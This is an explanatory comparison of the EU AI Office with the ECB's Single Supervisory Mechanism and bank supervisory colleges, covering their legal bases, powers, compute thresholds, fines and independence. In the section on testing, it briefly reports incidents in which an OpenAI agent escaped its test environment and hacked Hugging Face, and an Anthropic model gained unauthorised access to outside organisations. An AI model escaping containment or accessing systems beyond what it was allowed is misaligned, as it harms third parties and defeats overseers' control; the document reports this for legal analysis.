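# The EU AI Office compared with the ECB's Single Supervisory Mechanism and supervisory colleges for banks

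## What are the AI Office, the Single Supervisory Mechanism and supervisory colleges?

The European Union supervises the most capable AI models through the AI Office, and its largest banks through the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), which the European Central Bank (ECB) leads. When a banking group has supervisors in several countries but no common supervisor, those supervisors meet in a supervisory college. All three deal with firms whose mistakes can do damage far from their headquarters, but they have little in common as institutions.

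The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them. The office is not a separate legal entity. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines the "AI Office" as a function of the Commission. Every reference to the office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission, so when the office asks a company for documents, the request legally comes from the Commission.

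The SSM consists of the ECB and the national bank supervisors of the participating countries. According to the ECB's *Frequently asked questions*, the 21 euro countries take part automatically, and other EU countries can join through "close cooperation". The ECB directly supervises more than 100 "significant" banks, which hold around 85% of banking assets in those countries. National supervisors supervise the other 2,000 or so, but the ECB can take over any of them at any time.

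A supervisory college is an ongoing forum for the authorities that supervise an international banking group, with a separate college for each group. A 2010 consultation text on the website of the Bank for International Settlements described colleges as "multilateral working groups of relevant supervisors". A college employs no inspectors and issues no licences, and any legal force it has comes from its member authorities.

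### Some EU vocabulary

A *regulation* is an EU law that applies directly in every member state. A *directive* sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own national law. An *implementing act*, usually adopted by the Commission, sets detailed rules for applying a law uniformly. The Council of the European Union consists of ministers from the national governments and adopts most EU laws jointly with the European Parliament. The Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, reviews whether the acts of EU institutions, including the Commission and the ECB, are legal.

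Part of EU banking law is set out in directives, which each country turns into its own national law. The SSM's founding law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013), requires the ECB to apply these national versions. On some points, an ECB supervisor therefore applies French law to a French bank and Italian law to an Italian one. The AI Act is a regulation, so the AI Office works from a single text.

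### Why the euro area centralised bank supervision

Until 2014 each euro country supervised its own banks, although the banks had spread across borders. The EU had created the European Banking Authority (EBA) in 2011 to draft common rules and help national supervisors cooperate, but national supervisors kept most of the responsibility for individual banks. The Council of the European Union concluded from the financial crisis that began in 2008 that "mere coordination is not enough", particularly among countries that share a currency.

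Sharing a currency mattered because of a feedback loop between banks and governments. When a large bank gets into trouble, its government borrows to rescue it. The government's debt rises, investors start to doubt that it can repay, and its bonds lose value. The country's other banks weaken too, because they hold many of those bonds and rely on the government to rescue them as a last resort. They then need more help from a government that can now borrow only at higher interest rates. Economists writing about the events of June 2012 on the policy website VoxEU called this the "doom loop" and gave Spain as an example.

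By that month the loop was well under way. *Post Summit Analysis* (2012), from the Brussels think tank EPC, put the borrowing costs of Italy and Spain at around 6 to 7% and described them as unsustainable. Spain had asked the EU rescue funds for up to €100 billion to support its banks.

On 29 June 2012, euro-area leaders declared it "imperative to break the vicious circle between banks and sovereigns" in the Council of the European Union's *Euro Area Summit Statement* (2012). They agreed that the Commission would propose a single supervisory mechanism involving the ECB. Once an effective one existed, the euro countries' joint rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, could put capital into struggling banks directly, without first lending the money to their governments. This order makes sense because few governments would want to pay to rescue banks that another country's authority had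 supervised badly.

The leaders could do this without changing the EU treaties, because Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union already allowed the Council to give the ECB specific tasks in bank supervision. The Council adopted the regulation on 15 October 2013, and the ECB took up its new tasks on 4 November 2014. Between those dates, according to the Council of the EU's *Single Supervisory Mechanism* page, supervisors reviewed the banks' balance sheets and ran stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a bad recession or market crash.

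Using the existing treaty also left the SSM with a rather roundabout way of making decisions. A Supervisory Board prepares each decision. It has a chair, a vice-chair, four ECB representatives and one representative from each participating country's supervisor. Because the ECB's main decision-making body is its Governing Council, which also sets interest rates, the Board sends it a complete draft. The draft counts as adopted unless the Governing Council objects within a period of at most ten working days.

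### Why colleges exist alongside it

Colleges are older than the SSM and have a much wider reach. According to the 2014 principles of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, supervisors of global banks had dealt with each other for decades but turned many of these arrangements into formal colleges only in the years just before the financial crisis. This shift to formal colleges sped up after the crisis with the G20's backing, even though the crisis had exposed the weaknesses of voluntary cooperation.

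Colleges address the problem of coordination between the supervisors of a banking group. Suppose a bank has its parent company in Paris and a subsidiary in Milan. France and Italy are both in the SSM, so if the ECB supervises the whole group, it has no other supervisor to coordinate with. The Council of the European Union provided that, in this case, the EU's rules on cooperation between authorities do not apply to the extent that the ECB is the only authority involved.

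Now the bank buys a subsidiary in Warsaw. Poland is in the EU but outside the SSM, and the Polish supervisor has its own legal responsibility for the subsidiary. The ECB is the *home supervisor*, in charge of the parent and the group as a whole, and the Polish authority is a *host supervisor*. Neither can give the other orders, so they need a college. The ECB has made colleges unnecessary for some groups, but it still sits in the colleges of others.

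In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) requires the supervisor of the whole banking group to set up one of these colleges. According to the EBA's *Colleges* page, they cover banks from the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) that have subsidiaries or significant branches in another EEA country. Supervisors from outside the EEA may join where relevant.

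Under the international guidelines that the BIS publishes, colleges are generally not decision-making bodies and do not replace national supervision. In the EU, however, one of the basic tasks of a college's members is to reach joint decisions on how much capital a cross-border group and its subsidiaries need, according to the EBA's *Supervisory colleges* page. Those decisions still belong to the authorities that jointly make them. Under *Article 116 Colleges of supervisors*, part of the same directive, a college does not change the rights and responsibilities of its members.

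### How the AI Office came about

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, focusing mainly on AI systems built for particular uses, such as sorting job applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its popularity caught EU legislators by surprise in 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The final law added a separate set of rules for the general-purpose models underlying products like ChatGPT.

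Parliament and Council negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. The Commission created the AI Office before Parliament and the Council adopted the Act, so that preparations could start as soon as possible. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February. It placed the office inside the Commission's department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, and drew its officials from staff already there. It also gave the office two tasks, which were to help enforce the Act and to support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI in Europe.

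The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, an August 2026 alert from the law firm WSGR, gives the two main dates for general-purpose models. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025 for models that reached the EU market from that day on, and the Commission's powers to investigate and punish breaches began on 2 August 2026. Nobody could enforce the duties during the year in between, which the AI Office spent receiving information and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

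The AI Office alone enforces the rules on models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. Marcelin (2026) calls this division a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament's research service. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, has since widened the office's powers over AI systems.

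Setup took about as long in both fields, with 28 months from the summit to the ECB's first day as supervisor and 30 months from the Commission's decision to the first day of enforcement. But the ECB could draw on national supervisors, who had a large body of qualified staff and what the Council of the European Union called "important and long-established expertise". The AI Office had no such profession to draw on, and in its decision the Commission gave the need to develop expertise at EU level as a reason for creating the office.

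| | AI Office | Single Supervisory Mechanism | Supervisory college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission | For significant banks, the Supervisory Board drafts and the ECB's Governing Council adopts by not objecting; for most matters at smaller banks, the national supervisor | The member authorities, each under its own powers, with some joint decisions |
| Who does the work | AI Office staff | Joint teams of ECB and national staff for significant banks; national supervisors for the rest | Staff of the member authorities; the group's home supervisor organises |
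| Firms under supervision | Providers of general-purpose AI models, and of certain AI systems | More than 100 significant banks directly, around 2,000 smaller ones indirectly | One cross-border banking group per college |
| Legal basis | AI Act (a regulation), as amended in 2026; Commission decision of January 2024 | Council Regulation 1024/2013, under Article 127(6) of the treaty | Article 116 of Directive 2013/36/EU, plus written arrangements between the members |

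### General-purpose models and the two meanings of "systemic"

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Marcelin gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. A chatbot or recruitment tool that runs on GPT-5 is an AI system, not a model, and has its own rules and possibly a different supervisor. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their market release.

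Some of these models count as models *with systemic risk*, and their providers have extra duties, such as evaluating the model and assessing its dangers. A model qualifies by reaching a certain level of capability, measured partly by the computing power used to train it, or by being designated by the Commission. The underlying test is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Taken literally, that bar rises every time a developer releases a stronger model. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act take much the same view, describing systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the leading models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact. Bank law has nothing quite like this. The best-known test for a significant bank is €30 billion in assets, a threshold that does not change when a competitor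 grows.

The word "systemic" can mislead anyone moving between AI regulation and bank supervision. Bank supervisors use it for trouble that spreads through the financial system. When one bank fails, the banks that lent to it take losses. Depositors elsewhere can panic and withdraw their money, so that even a sound bank runs out of cash. The danger comes from the connections between firms as much as from problems inside the first one, and it need not start with a large bank. The Council of the European Union said it extended the ECB's role to all banks because smaller ones can also threaten financial stability.

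The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not depend on the provider's finances. A model could pose such a risk by helping someone shut down a hospital network, even if its developer were making record profits. The developer's bankruptcy would not in itself be a systemic risk under the Act, although many customers would suffer.

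There is some overlap, because the Act's definition also requires that the harm can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from a model into the products other companies build on it. This looks a bit like contagion, but the harm moves down the supply chain from one source. A banking panic can spread between banks that have never done business with each other, because depositors cannot tell which of them are safe.

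A supervisor's tools depend on the kind of risk it faces. The ECB can order a bank to hold more capital than the general rules require, which helps because capital absorbs losses before they reach anyone else. Extra capital at an AI developer might pay for some of the damage a model causes, but it would not make the model less capable of causing it.

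## What may each supervisor require, and of whom?

The ECB supervises banks as whole companies, from licensing until they lose their licence. The AI Office supervises particular models and systems that companies offer in the EU, and it has far less power over how those companies run themselves. Most of the differences in their powers follow from this. Supervisory colleges have no powers of their own.

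### Which banks come under the ECB

Article 4 of the SSM's founding regulation gives the ECB a fixed list of tasks. The Council of the European Union limited them to *prudential* supervision, which concerns whether a bank is sound enough to survive its losses. The ECB grants and withdraws banking licences, and decides whether a buyer may take a large stake in a bank. It enforces the rules on capital, on lending too much to a single customer, and on liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets a bank needs to repay depositors). It also checks how the bank is run, including whether its directors are suitable and how it pays its staff. Some banks calculate their capital needs with their own statistical models, which the ECB checks.

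To guard against future losses, the ECB reviews each bank's risks, runs stress tests and can raise a bank's capital requirement as a result. It also deals with recovery plans, in which a bank sets out how it would rescue itself in a crisis.

The ECB decides on licences and large share purchases for every bank in the participating countries. For most other tasks, it directly supervises only "significant" banks. Under Article 6(4), a bank normally counts as significant if its assets exceed €30 billion or 20% of its country's GDP. The GDP test does not apply to banks with less than €5 billion in assets.

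A bank with €25 billion in assets falls below the €30 billion threshold. But if its home country has a GDP of €100 billion, the bank's assets equal 25% of GDP and it comes under the ECB anyway. In a country with a GDP of €1 trillion, the same bank's assets would equal 2.5% of GDP, and it would normally stay with the national supervisor. This makes sense because a failure that a large economy could absorb might ruin a small one.

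In the European Central Bank's *Significance Assessment* (2025), Revolut's European holding company passed the GDP test in Lithuania, MDB Group in Malta and OTP Luxembourg in Slovenia. The ECB already supervised all three for other reasons.

The three most significant banks in each participating country normally qualify for direct ECB supervision whatever their size, and so do banks that have requested or received direct help from the euro area's rescue funds. The ECB can also classify a bank as significant because of its cross-border business, or after the national supervisor has pointed out its importance to the domestic economy. The Lithuanian bank Artea used to qualify as one of its country's top three, and the ECB now supervises it under a power to take over the supervision of smaller banks. On 1 January 2026 the ECB directly supervised 112 significant banking groups, containing 820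 separate entities.

### Which AI models count as systemic

Under its test for systemic risk, the AI Act presumes that a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one addition or multiplication.

A common approximation for the number of operations is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

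*Parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and *tokens* are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to about six.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or 3.6 times the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

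The 2026 amendments left the threshold at 10^25 operations, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that Parliament or the Council can block. It will probably have to at some point, because computing power is only a rough guide to capability. Better training methods let a developer get the same performance from fewer operations, so a dangerous model could stay below the threshold. Cheaper hardware also lets companies far from the frontier reach it.

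Until the Commission changes the threshold, it can deal with both errors case by case. It can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a formal warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

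Article 52 of the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that its model will meet it (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 52 AI Act*). A company that plans a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations would know well before the run ended that its model would meet the test. A notification is much weaker than a licence application, because the developer can carry on once it has sent the notification, while a new bank cannot open until it has its licence.

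### Which AI systems come under the AI Office

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 75(1) of the AI Act to give the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from another company in the same group. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so the AI Office supervises it. If an unrelated start-up builds a recruitment tool on GPT-5, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool.

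Some systems stay with national authorities even when the same company made the model:

- systems related to products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

Under the exception for financial institutions, the AI Office would not supervise a bank's own credit-scoring system, even if the bank also had its own general-purpose model. The European Parliament and Council justified the exceptions mainly on the grounds that some sectors already have specialist supervision.

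The AI Office is also solely responsible for AI systems in the very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This is true no matter who made the underlying model, and the exceptions above do not apply.

In both cases, the office supervises the companies that provide the systems. It supervises companies that use them only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group as the provider. For example, the national authority still supervises an accountancy firm that uses ChatGPT.

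The AI Office will have something close to a licensing role for a few systems. If a high-risk system that it supervises needs an outside assessment before sale, the office is responsible for it, although independent testing bodies will carry it out on the Commission's behalf. The high-risk rules start to apply only in December 2027. The office has no equivalent role for general-purpose models, however capable they are.

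### Supervising a company and supervising a product

Because the ECB supervises the whole bank, it can respond to trouble in any department. If a bank's loan officers were excellent but its trading desk was reckless, the ECB could act on the trading risks before the losses reached anyone else. It can also demand information from companies to which a bank has outsourced work, which could include an AI developer.

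The AI Office must base its supervision on a particular model or system. One developer might have a model with systemic risk, several ordinary models and a few it has never released, and the office's powers would differ for each. The Act gives the office no power to decide whether a developer's chief executive is fit for the job or whether its bonus scheme rewards recklessness. The office can look at internal safety procedures when they are relevant to a model's risks, but it has no general duty to make sure the company is well run.

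The product approach reaches further geographically. The ECB's tasks cover banks with an establishment in a participating country. A developer in California can come under the AI Act without a European office, because the duties begin when its model becomes available on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this can happen through a download, a cloud service or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model). Internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU.

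### Does the AI Act cover accidents during testing?

As a product law, the AI Act must set a point at which a product comes into existence, and it mostly sets that point at market release. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any model before its release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that this matches the exclusion in the definition of a general-purpose model. The Digital Omnibus changed other parts of Article 2 but not these two exclusions.

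This became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, covered the resulting inquiries and reported that lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to testing because of its research exemption.

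If the developer has never released the model and is only testing it, the lawyers have a strong case. The words "research, testing or development" describe what the company was doing, and Article 2(8) contains no exception for tests that go badly. It does contain an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world, but it would be a stretch to call its escape a trial of that kind.

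A provider would struggle to use the exclusion in Article 2(8) for further tests on a model already on the EU market, because the exclusion covers work before release.

The AI Act may also cover a model that a company uses for its own work but has not released. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception is a model that does not have systemic risk, does not affect people's rights, and is used purely internally in a way that is not essential to anything the company provides to others. A developer that uses a model with systemic risk in its European offices might therefore come under the Act without selling the model to anyone. It is much less clear whether the same holds for a developer that uses such a model only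 in the United States.

Bank supervision has no comparable gap. If a bank loses €2 billion on a trading strategy it was only trying out, the ECB can still act on the loss. The ECB also checks banks' internal models, which they never sell. An AI lab could do serious damage with a model it was only trying out, but the AI Office might first have to argue that the law applied.

### What each supervisor has to show before it acts

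The rules for the ECB are in Articles 10, 14 and 16 of the SSM regulation, which the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume I* (2026) reprints. The AI Office's powers over models are in Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, and the power to order interim measures is in a separate Commission regulation.

| Power | What the supervisor has to show |
|---|---|
| **ECB:** demand information | The ECB needs it for its tasks |
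| **ECB:** demand extra capital, stop dividends, restrict business and similar measures | One of three things: a breach of the rules, evidence of a likely breach within 12 months, or a review finding that the bank's management, capital or liquidity does not properly cover its risks |
| **ECB:** remove a director | The director does not meet the legal requirements for the post |
| **ECB:** withdraw a licence | One of the grounds in EU or national law applies; the ECB consults the national supervisor unless that supervisor made the proposal |
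| **AI Office:** demand documents and information | The request helps to assess compliance; no suspicion of a breach is necessary |
| **AI Office:** evaluate a model | Existing information is not enough to judge compliance, or there is a systemic risk to investigate; the office first consults the AI Board of member-state representatives |
| **AI Office:** require steps to comply | The steps are necessary and appropriate for meeting the provider's duties under Articles 53 and 54 |
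| **AI Office:** require measures to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern" |
| **AI Office:** restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| **AI Office:** order interim measures | There is an urgent risk of serious damage, and the provider appears to have broken the Act |

Under its 12-month rule, the ECB can act while a bank is still obeying the law. For example, suppose a bank must keep its capital at 10% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk). If its ratio is 11% and falling by 0.4 percentage points a quarter, it will be in breach after nine months, at 9.8%. The ECB can use this trend as evidence and stop the dividend now, while the bank still has profit to retain.

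The ECB's power to act after a review is broader still, because it can act even when no breach has occurred or is forecast, as long as it finds that the bank does not manage or cover its risks soundly. It can then order the bank to sell off risky activities, limit bonuses or set a deadline for a recovery plan, among many other measures. It can also withdraw the bank's licence, which ends the business. Before doing so on its own initiative, it must give the national authorities enough time to decide on a rescue or an orderly closure.

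The AI Office normally starts by asking for documents. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) suggests that it could routinely send requests to every company that has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself, which may include access to the source code. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. This does not require a suspected breach, so the office can examine a dangerous model even if its provider has completed all its paperwork.

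The final step is to request measures from the provider, which can face a fine if it refuses. The office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments legally binding.

The wording on the European Commission's *Article 93* page is a bit odd. The office can order a provider to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties for ordinary general-purpose models and for providers outside the EU, but the page doesn't list Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. To make a provider reduce a systemic risk, the office apparently has to evaluate the model first and reach a serious and substantiated concern. Yet the only test for taking the model off the market, a much harsher measure, is that it be necessary and appropriate. A provider could still challenge a withdrawal in court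 as disproportionate, so in practice the office would want an evaluation to support it.

Taking a model off the market also works better when the model runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can switch off access. If the provider has published the model's weights (the trained parameters), anyone who downloaded them still has a copy, which the provider can't delete even if ordered to.

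The European Commission gave itself an emergency power, presumably because evaluations take time. Article 5(3) of its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To use this power, the Commission needs an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that on a first look the provider seems to have broken the Act.

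This second condition makes the power narrower than the ECB's. If a provider complied fully and still discovered that its model helps people make weapons, the Commission could not use the emergency power against that model and would have to carry out an evaluation and act under Article 93 instead. The ECB can act before a likely breach, and a bank's capital usually falls over months, whereas a new model can create a new danger on the day of its release.

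The emergency power might not survive a court challenge. The Commission based its regulation on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining proceedings. Neither mentions interim measures. A provider that lost access to the EU market could reasonably ask the Court of Justice whether a procedural regulation can create such a power. The Commission would probably answer that it can already restrict models under Article 93 and that the regulation only sets out how to do so in an emergency.

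### Fines

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models who intentionally or negligently break the Act's rules, give false or incomplete information, refuse access for an evaluation or ignore a required measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for refusals as for other breaches. The 1% figure may come from Article 99, which has a 1% tier for misleading information about AI systems. The difference matters because, with a lower ceiling for refusals, a provider with a serious breach to hide could save money by refusing to cooperate.

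The ECB's maximum fine is higher for large firms. Under Article 18 of the SSM regulation, the ECB can fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover, or up to twice the profits gained or losses avoided through the breach. If the bank is a subsidiary, the turnover of the whole group counts. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million under Article 101 of the AI Act and up to €1 billion under the ECB's 10% rule. For small firms, the AI Act's maximum is higher because it is never below €15 million. A developer with €100 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million under the Act, compared with €10 million under the 10% rule.

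The ECB can impose these fines itself only for breaches of directly applicable EU law. Where the rule comes from a directive, and so applies through national law, the ECB must ask the national supervisor to open the case. National supervisors can also punish individual managers, whereas fines under Article 101 fall only on the provider.

For AI systems, the AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. The rules for models are less clear. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" but sets no ceiling and does not list it among the Commission's powers.

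Before fining a model provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine. Each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court. The provider can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

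## How independent is each supervisor?

A supervisor can come under pressure from several sources. Governments may want to protect a company that employs many of their voters. The European Commission may be concerned about a trade deal. The supervised firms can offer the supervisor's staff better-paid jobs, and the supervisor's own institution may have goals that conflict with strict supervision.

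The ECB has strong legal protection from governments and from the Commission, but it also sets interest rates, and critics think this can conflict with supervising banks. The AI Office has no independence from the Commission, because legally it is the Commission. A supervisory college is only as independent as its members, each of which works under its own law.

### Who decides for the AI Office?

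AI Office staff work on cases, but the Commission decides them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*, the Commission must develop EU expertise in AI through the office, and member states must make the office's work easier. The article does not provide for a director or board.

The AI Office's decisions under the 2026 amendments are also Commission decisions, because the Act's definition of the office still applies. However, the European Parliament and Council worded the new articles on AI systems as if the office were a separate authority, writing that "the AI Office" may start investigations, adopt decisions and impose fines. The European Commission was clearer in its July 2026 procedural regulation on models, where "the Commission" opens and closes proceedings and controls access to the case file.

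Under the European Commission's rules of procedure, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024), the president and the other commissioners act as a "College" and share responsibility for decisions. The College has 27 members, one from each member state, and can decide by majority. Staff can also circulate a draft in writing, which passes without a meeting if no commissioner objects by the deadline. The College can authorise one commissioner or a senior official to take certain decisions.

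An official would probably sign a routine request for documents. But the whole College of Commissioners, including the commissioner for trade, would more likely decide on a fine of several hundred million euros or an order to take a popular model off the market.

The Commission can also reorganise the office. Article 88 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to entrust model supervision to the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission". A future Commission could presumably move the office to another department or replace its head without a change to the Act.

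Article 17(3) of the Treaty on European Union protects the Commission's independence by barring commissioners from seeking or taking instructions from any government or other outside body. If the AI Office investigated a French developer, the French president could not legally order the Commission to drop the case.

Article 17 doesn't protect the office's staff from the commissioners, though, or stop the commissioners from weighing a case against their other priorities, such as a trade dispute with the United States. Because national governments propose commissioners for five-year terms, a commissioner who wants a second term has some reason to keep their government happy.

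### How the law protects the ECB from governments

Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the ECB and the national central banks from seeking or taking instructions from EU institutions, governments or any other body. How far this covers supervision is open to dispute, because the article refers to tasks that the treaties and the ECB's statute confer, while the ECB's detailed supervisory tasks come from a Council regulation. The article also doesn't cover national supervisors that are not central banks, such as Germany's BaFin, which the finance ministry normally oversees.

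The SSM regulation (EUR-Lex) fills both gaps. Article 19 requires the ECB and the national supervisors to act independently when carrying out SSM tasks, and it bars members of the Supervisory Board from taking instructions from any public or private body. The German finance minister, for example, has no right to tell BaFin's representative how to vote on a bank. Article 19 is easier to change than Article 130, but every government in the Council would still have to agree.

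The rules for appointing and removing the board's chair make the chair hard to pressure. The ECB proposes a candidate after an open selection, Parliament must approve the candidate, and the Council makes the appointment. The chair serves a single five-year term and so does not have to seek reappointment. The Council can remove the chair only for serious misconduct or failure to keep meeting the conditions of the job, and only if the ECB proposes it and Parliament agrees. The head of the AI Office is a Commission official and has no comparable protection.

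In practice, the ECB has gone against the wishes of a large government. In March 2025 it allowed the Italian bank UniCredit to raise its stake in Germany's Commerzbank to as much as 29.9%, although the German government openly opposed a takeover.

Governments can still use their own laws to obstruct bank takeovers. When UniCredit also tried to buy an Italian rival, Banco BPM, the Italian government imposed conditions under its national security powers, and UniCredit withdrew its bid in July 2025.

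### How a decision passes through the ECB

If the staff supervising a bank think it needs an extra €500 million of capital, they first let the bank comment, because the ECB may base its decision only on objections the bank has been able to answer. If the ECB has to act urgently to prevent significant damage to the financial system, it can adopt a provisional decision and hear the bank afterwards.

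The draft then goes to the Supervisory Board. With 21 participating countries, a full board has 27 members, 21 of whom represent national supervisors. Each member has one vote, a simple majority decides, and the chair breaks ties. The national representatives could therefore outvote the ECB's side whenever they agreed, although all members have a legal duty to act in the interest of the EU as a whole.

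If the board approves the draft, the draft goes to the Governing Council, which consists of the ECB's six-member Executive Board and the governors of the euro countries' central banks. If the Council doesn't object by the deadline (at most ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency), the draft is adopted without a vote and the bank has to find the €500 million.

If the Governing Council objects, it must give its reasons in writing, in particular any concerns about monetary policy. A national supervisor affected by the case can dispute the objection before a mediation panel, which has one member per participating country and decides by simple majority.

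Silence counts as consent in both the ECB's procedure and the Commission's written procedure, but the two differ in who writes the drafts and who can block them. An ECB draft comes from a board of bank supervisors who are legally required to act independently of governments, while an AI Office draft comes from officials who work under a commissioner. Commissioners responsible for subjects like farming and defence are among those who can block the AI Office's draft.

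### Does setting interest rates get in the way?

The ECB's main job is to keep prices stable, which sometimes means raising interest rates. Higher rates reduce the market value of the bonds that banks already own, and a weak bank could fail as a result. A central bank that would take the blame for the failure might be tempted to keep rates too low. It might also be lenient with a troubled bank to avoid upsetting the markets with a public crackdown just before an important rate decision.

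Article 25 of the SSM regulation is supposed to keep the ECB's bank supervision separate from its monetary policy. When the ECB supervises banks, it may pursue only the objectives of that regulation. Its supervisory staff have separate reporting lines from its monetary policy staff, and the Governing Council must discuss the two subjects in separate meetings with separate agendas. The ECB must also publish its rules on what information the two sides may exchange.

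Critics doubt that separate meetings on monetary policy and supervision are enough when the same people attend both. Jens Weidmann, who was president of Germany's central bank when the SSM began, wanted a treaty change to separate the two functions more firmly. According to the preamble to the SSM regulation, the Commission also suggested in 2012 that a treaty change could take the separation further. The critics have a point, because Article 26 mentions monetary policy as a reason for the Governing Council to object but doesn't limit it to that reason.

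There is a decent argument, however, for keeping the functions close together, because a central bank lends to commercial banks and needs to know whether they can repay. Article 25 leaves in place the ECB's own checks on whether these borrowers are solvent.

### Promoting AI and supervising it

The AI Office has a similar conflict and fewer safeguards. Besides enforcing the AI Act, it must contribute to the EU's competitiveness and economic growth. The European Commission told it to do this partly by working with companies and start-ups to promote "innovation ecosystems". The office must also follow the annual management plan of its department, which promotes European technology as well as regulating it.

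The 2026 amendments gave the office another supporting role by allowing it to run a regulatory sandbox for the kinds of AI systems it supervises. Companies can use the sandbox to develop and test systems in a controlled environment before release, and smaller companies get priority. The office could therefore help a start-up build a system and then have to investigate it a year later.

The AI Office might find a serious risk in a new model from a European developer that the Commission hopes will compete with OpenAI. An official who recommended restricting the model would be harming a company that colleagues at the Commission are trying to help. The official might still recommend it, but a bank supervisor in the same position could cite Article 25 of the SSM Regulation, which forbids the ECB to let its other tasks determine its supervision. The AI Act and the decision that set up the office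 contain no such rule.

The Commission could put the staff who promote AI and the staff who investigate it in separate teams without changing the law. This would probably help, but it would not remove the conflict, because the AI Act aims both to promote the uptake of AI and to protect people from its risks. The ECB's supervisory objectives are mainly the soundness of banks and the stability of the financial system, which conflict with each other much less often.

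### Distance from the supervised firms

A supervisor who hopes to work for a bank may be reluctant to antagonize it. Article 31 of the SSM regulation requires the ECB to check for conflicts of interest when supervisory staff or board members take a new job within two years of leaving. The ECB must include statistics on these checks in its annual report.

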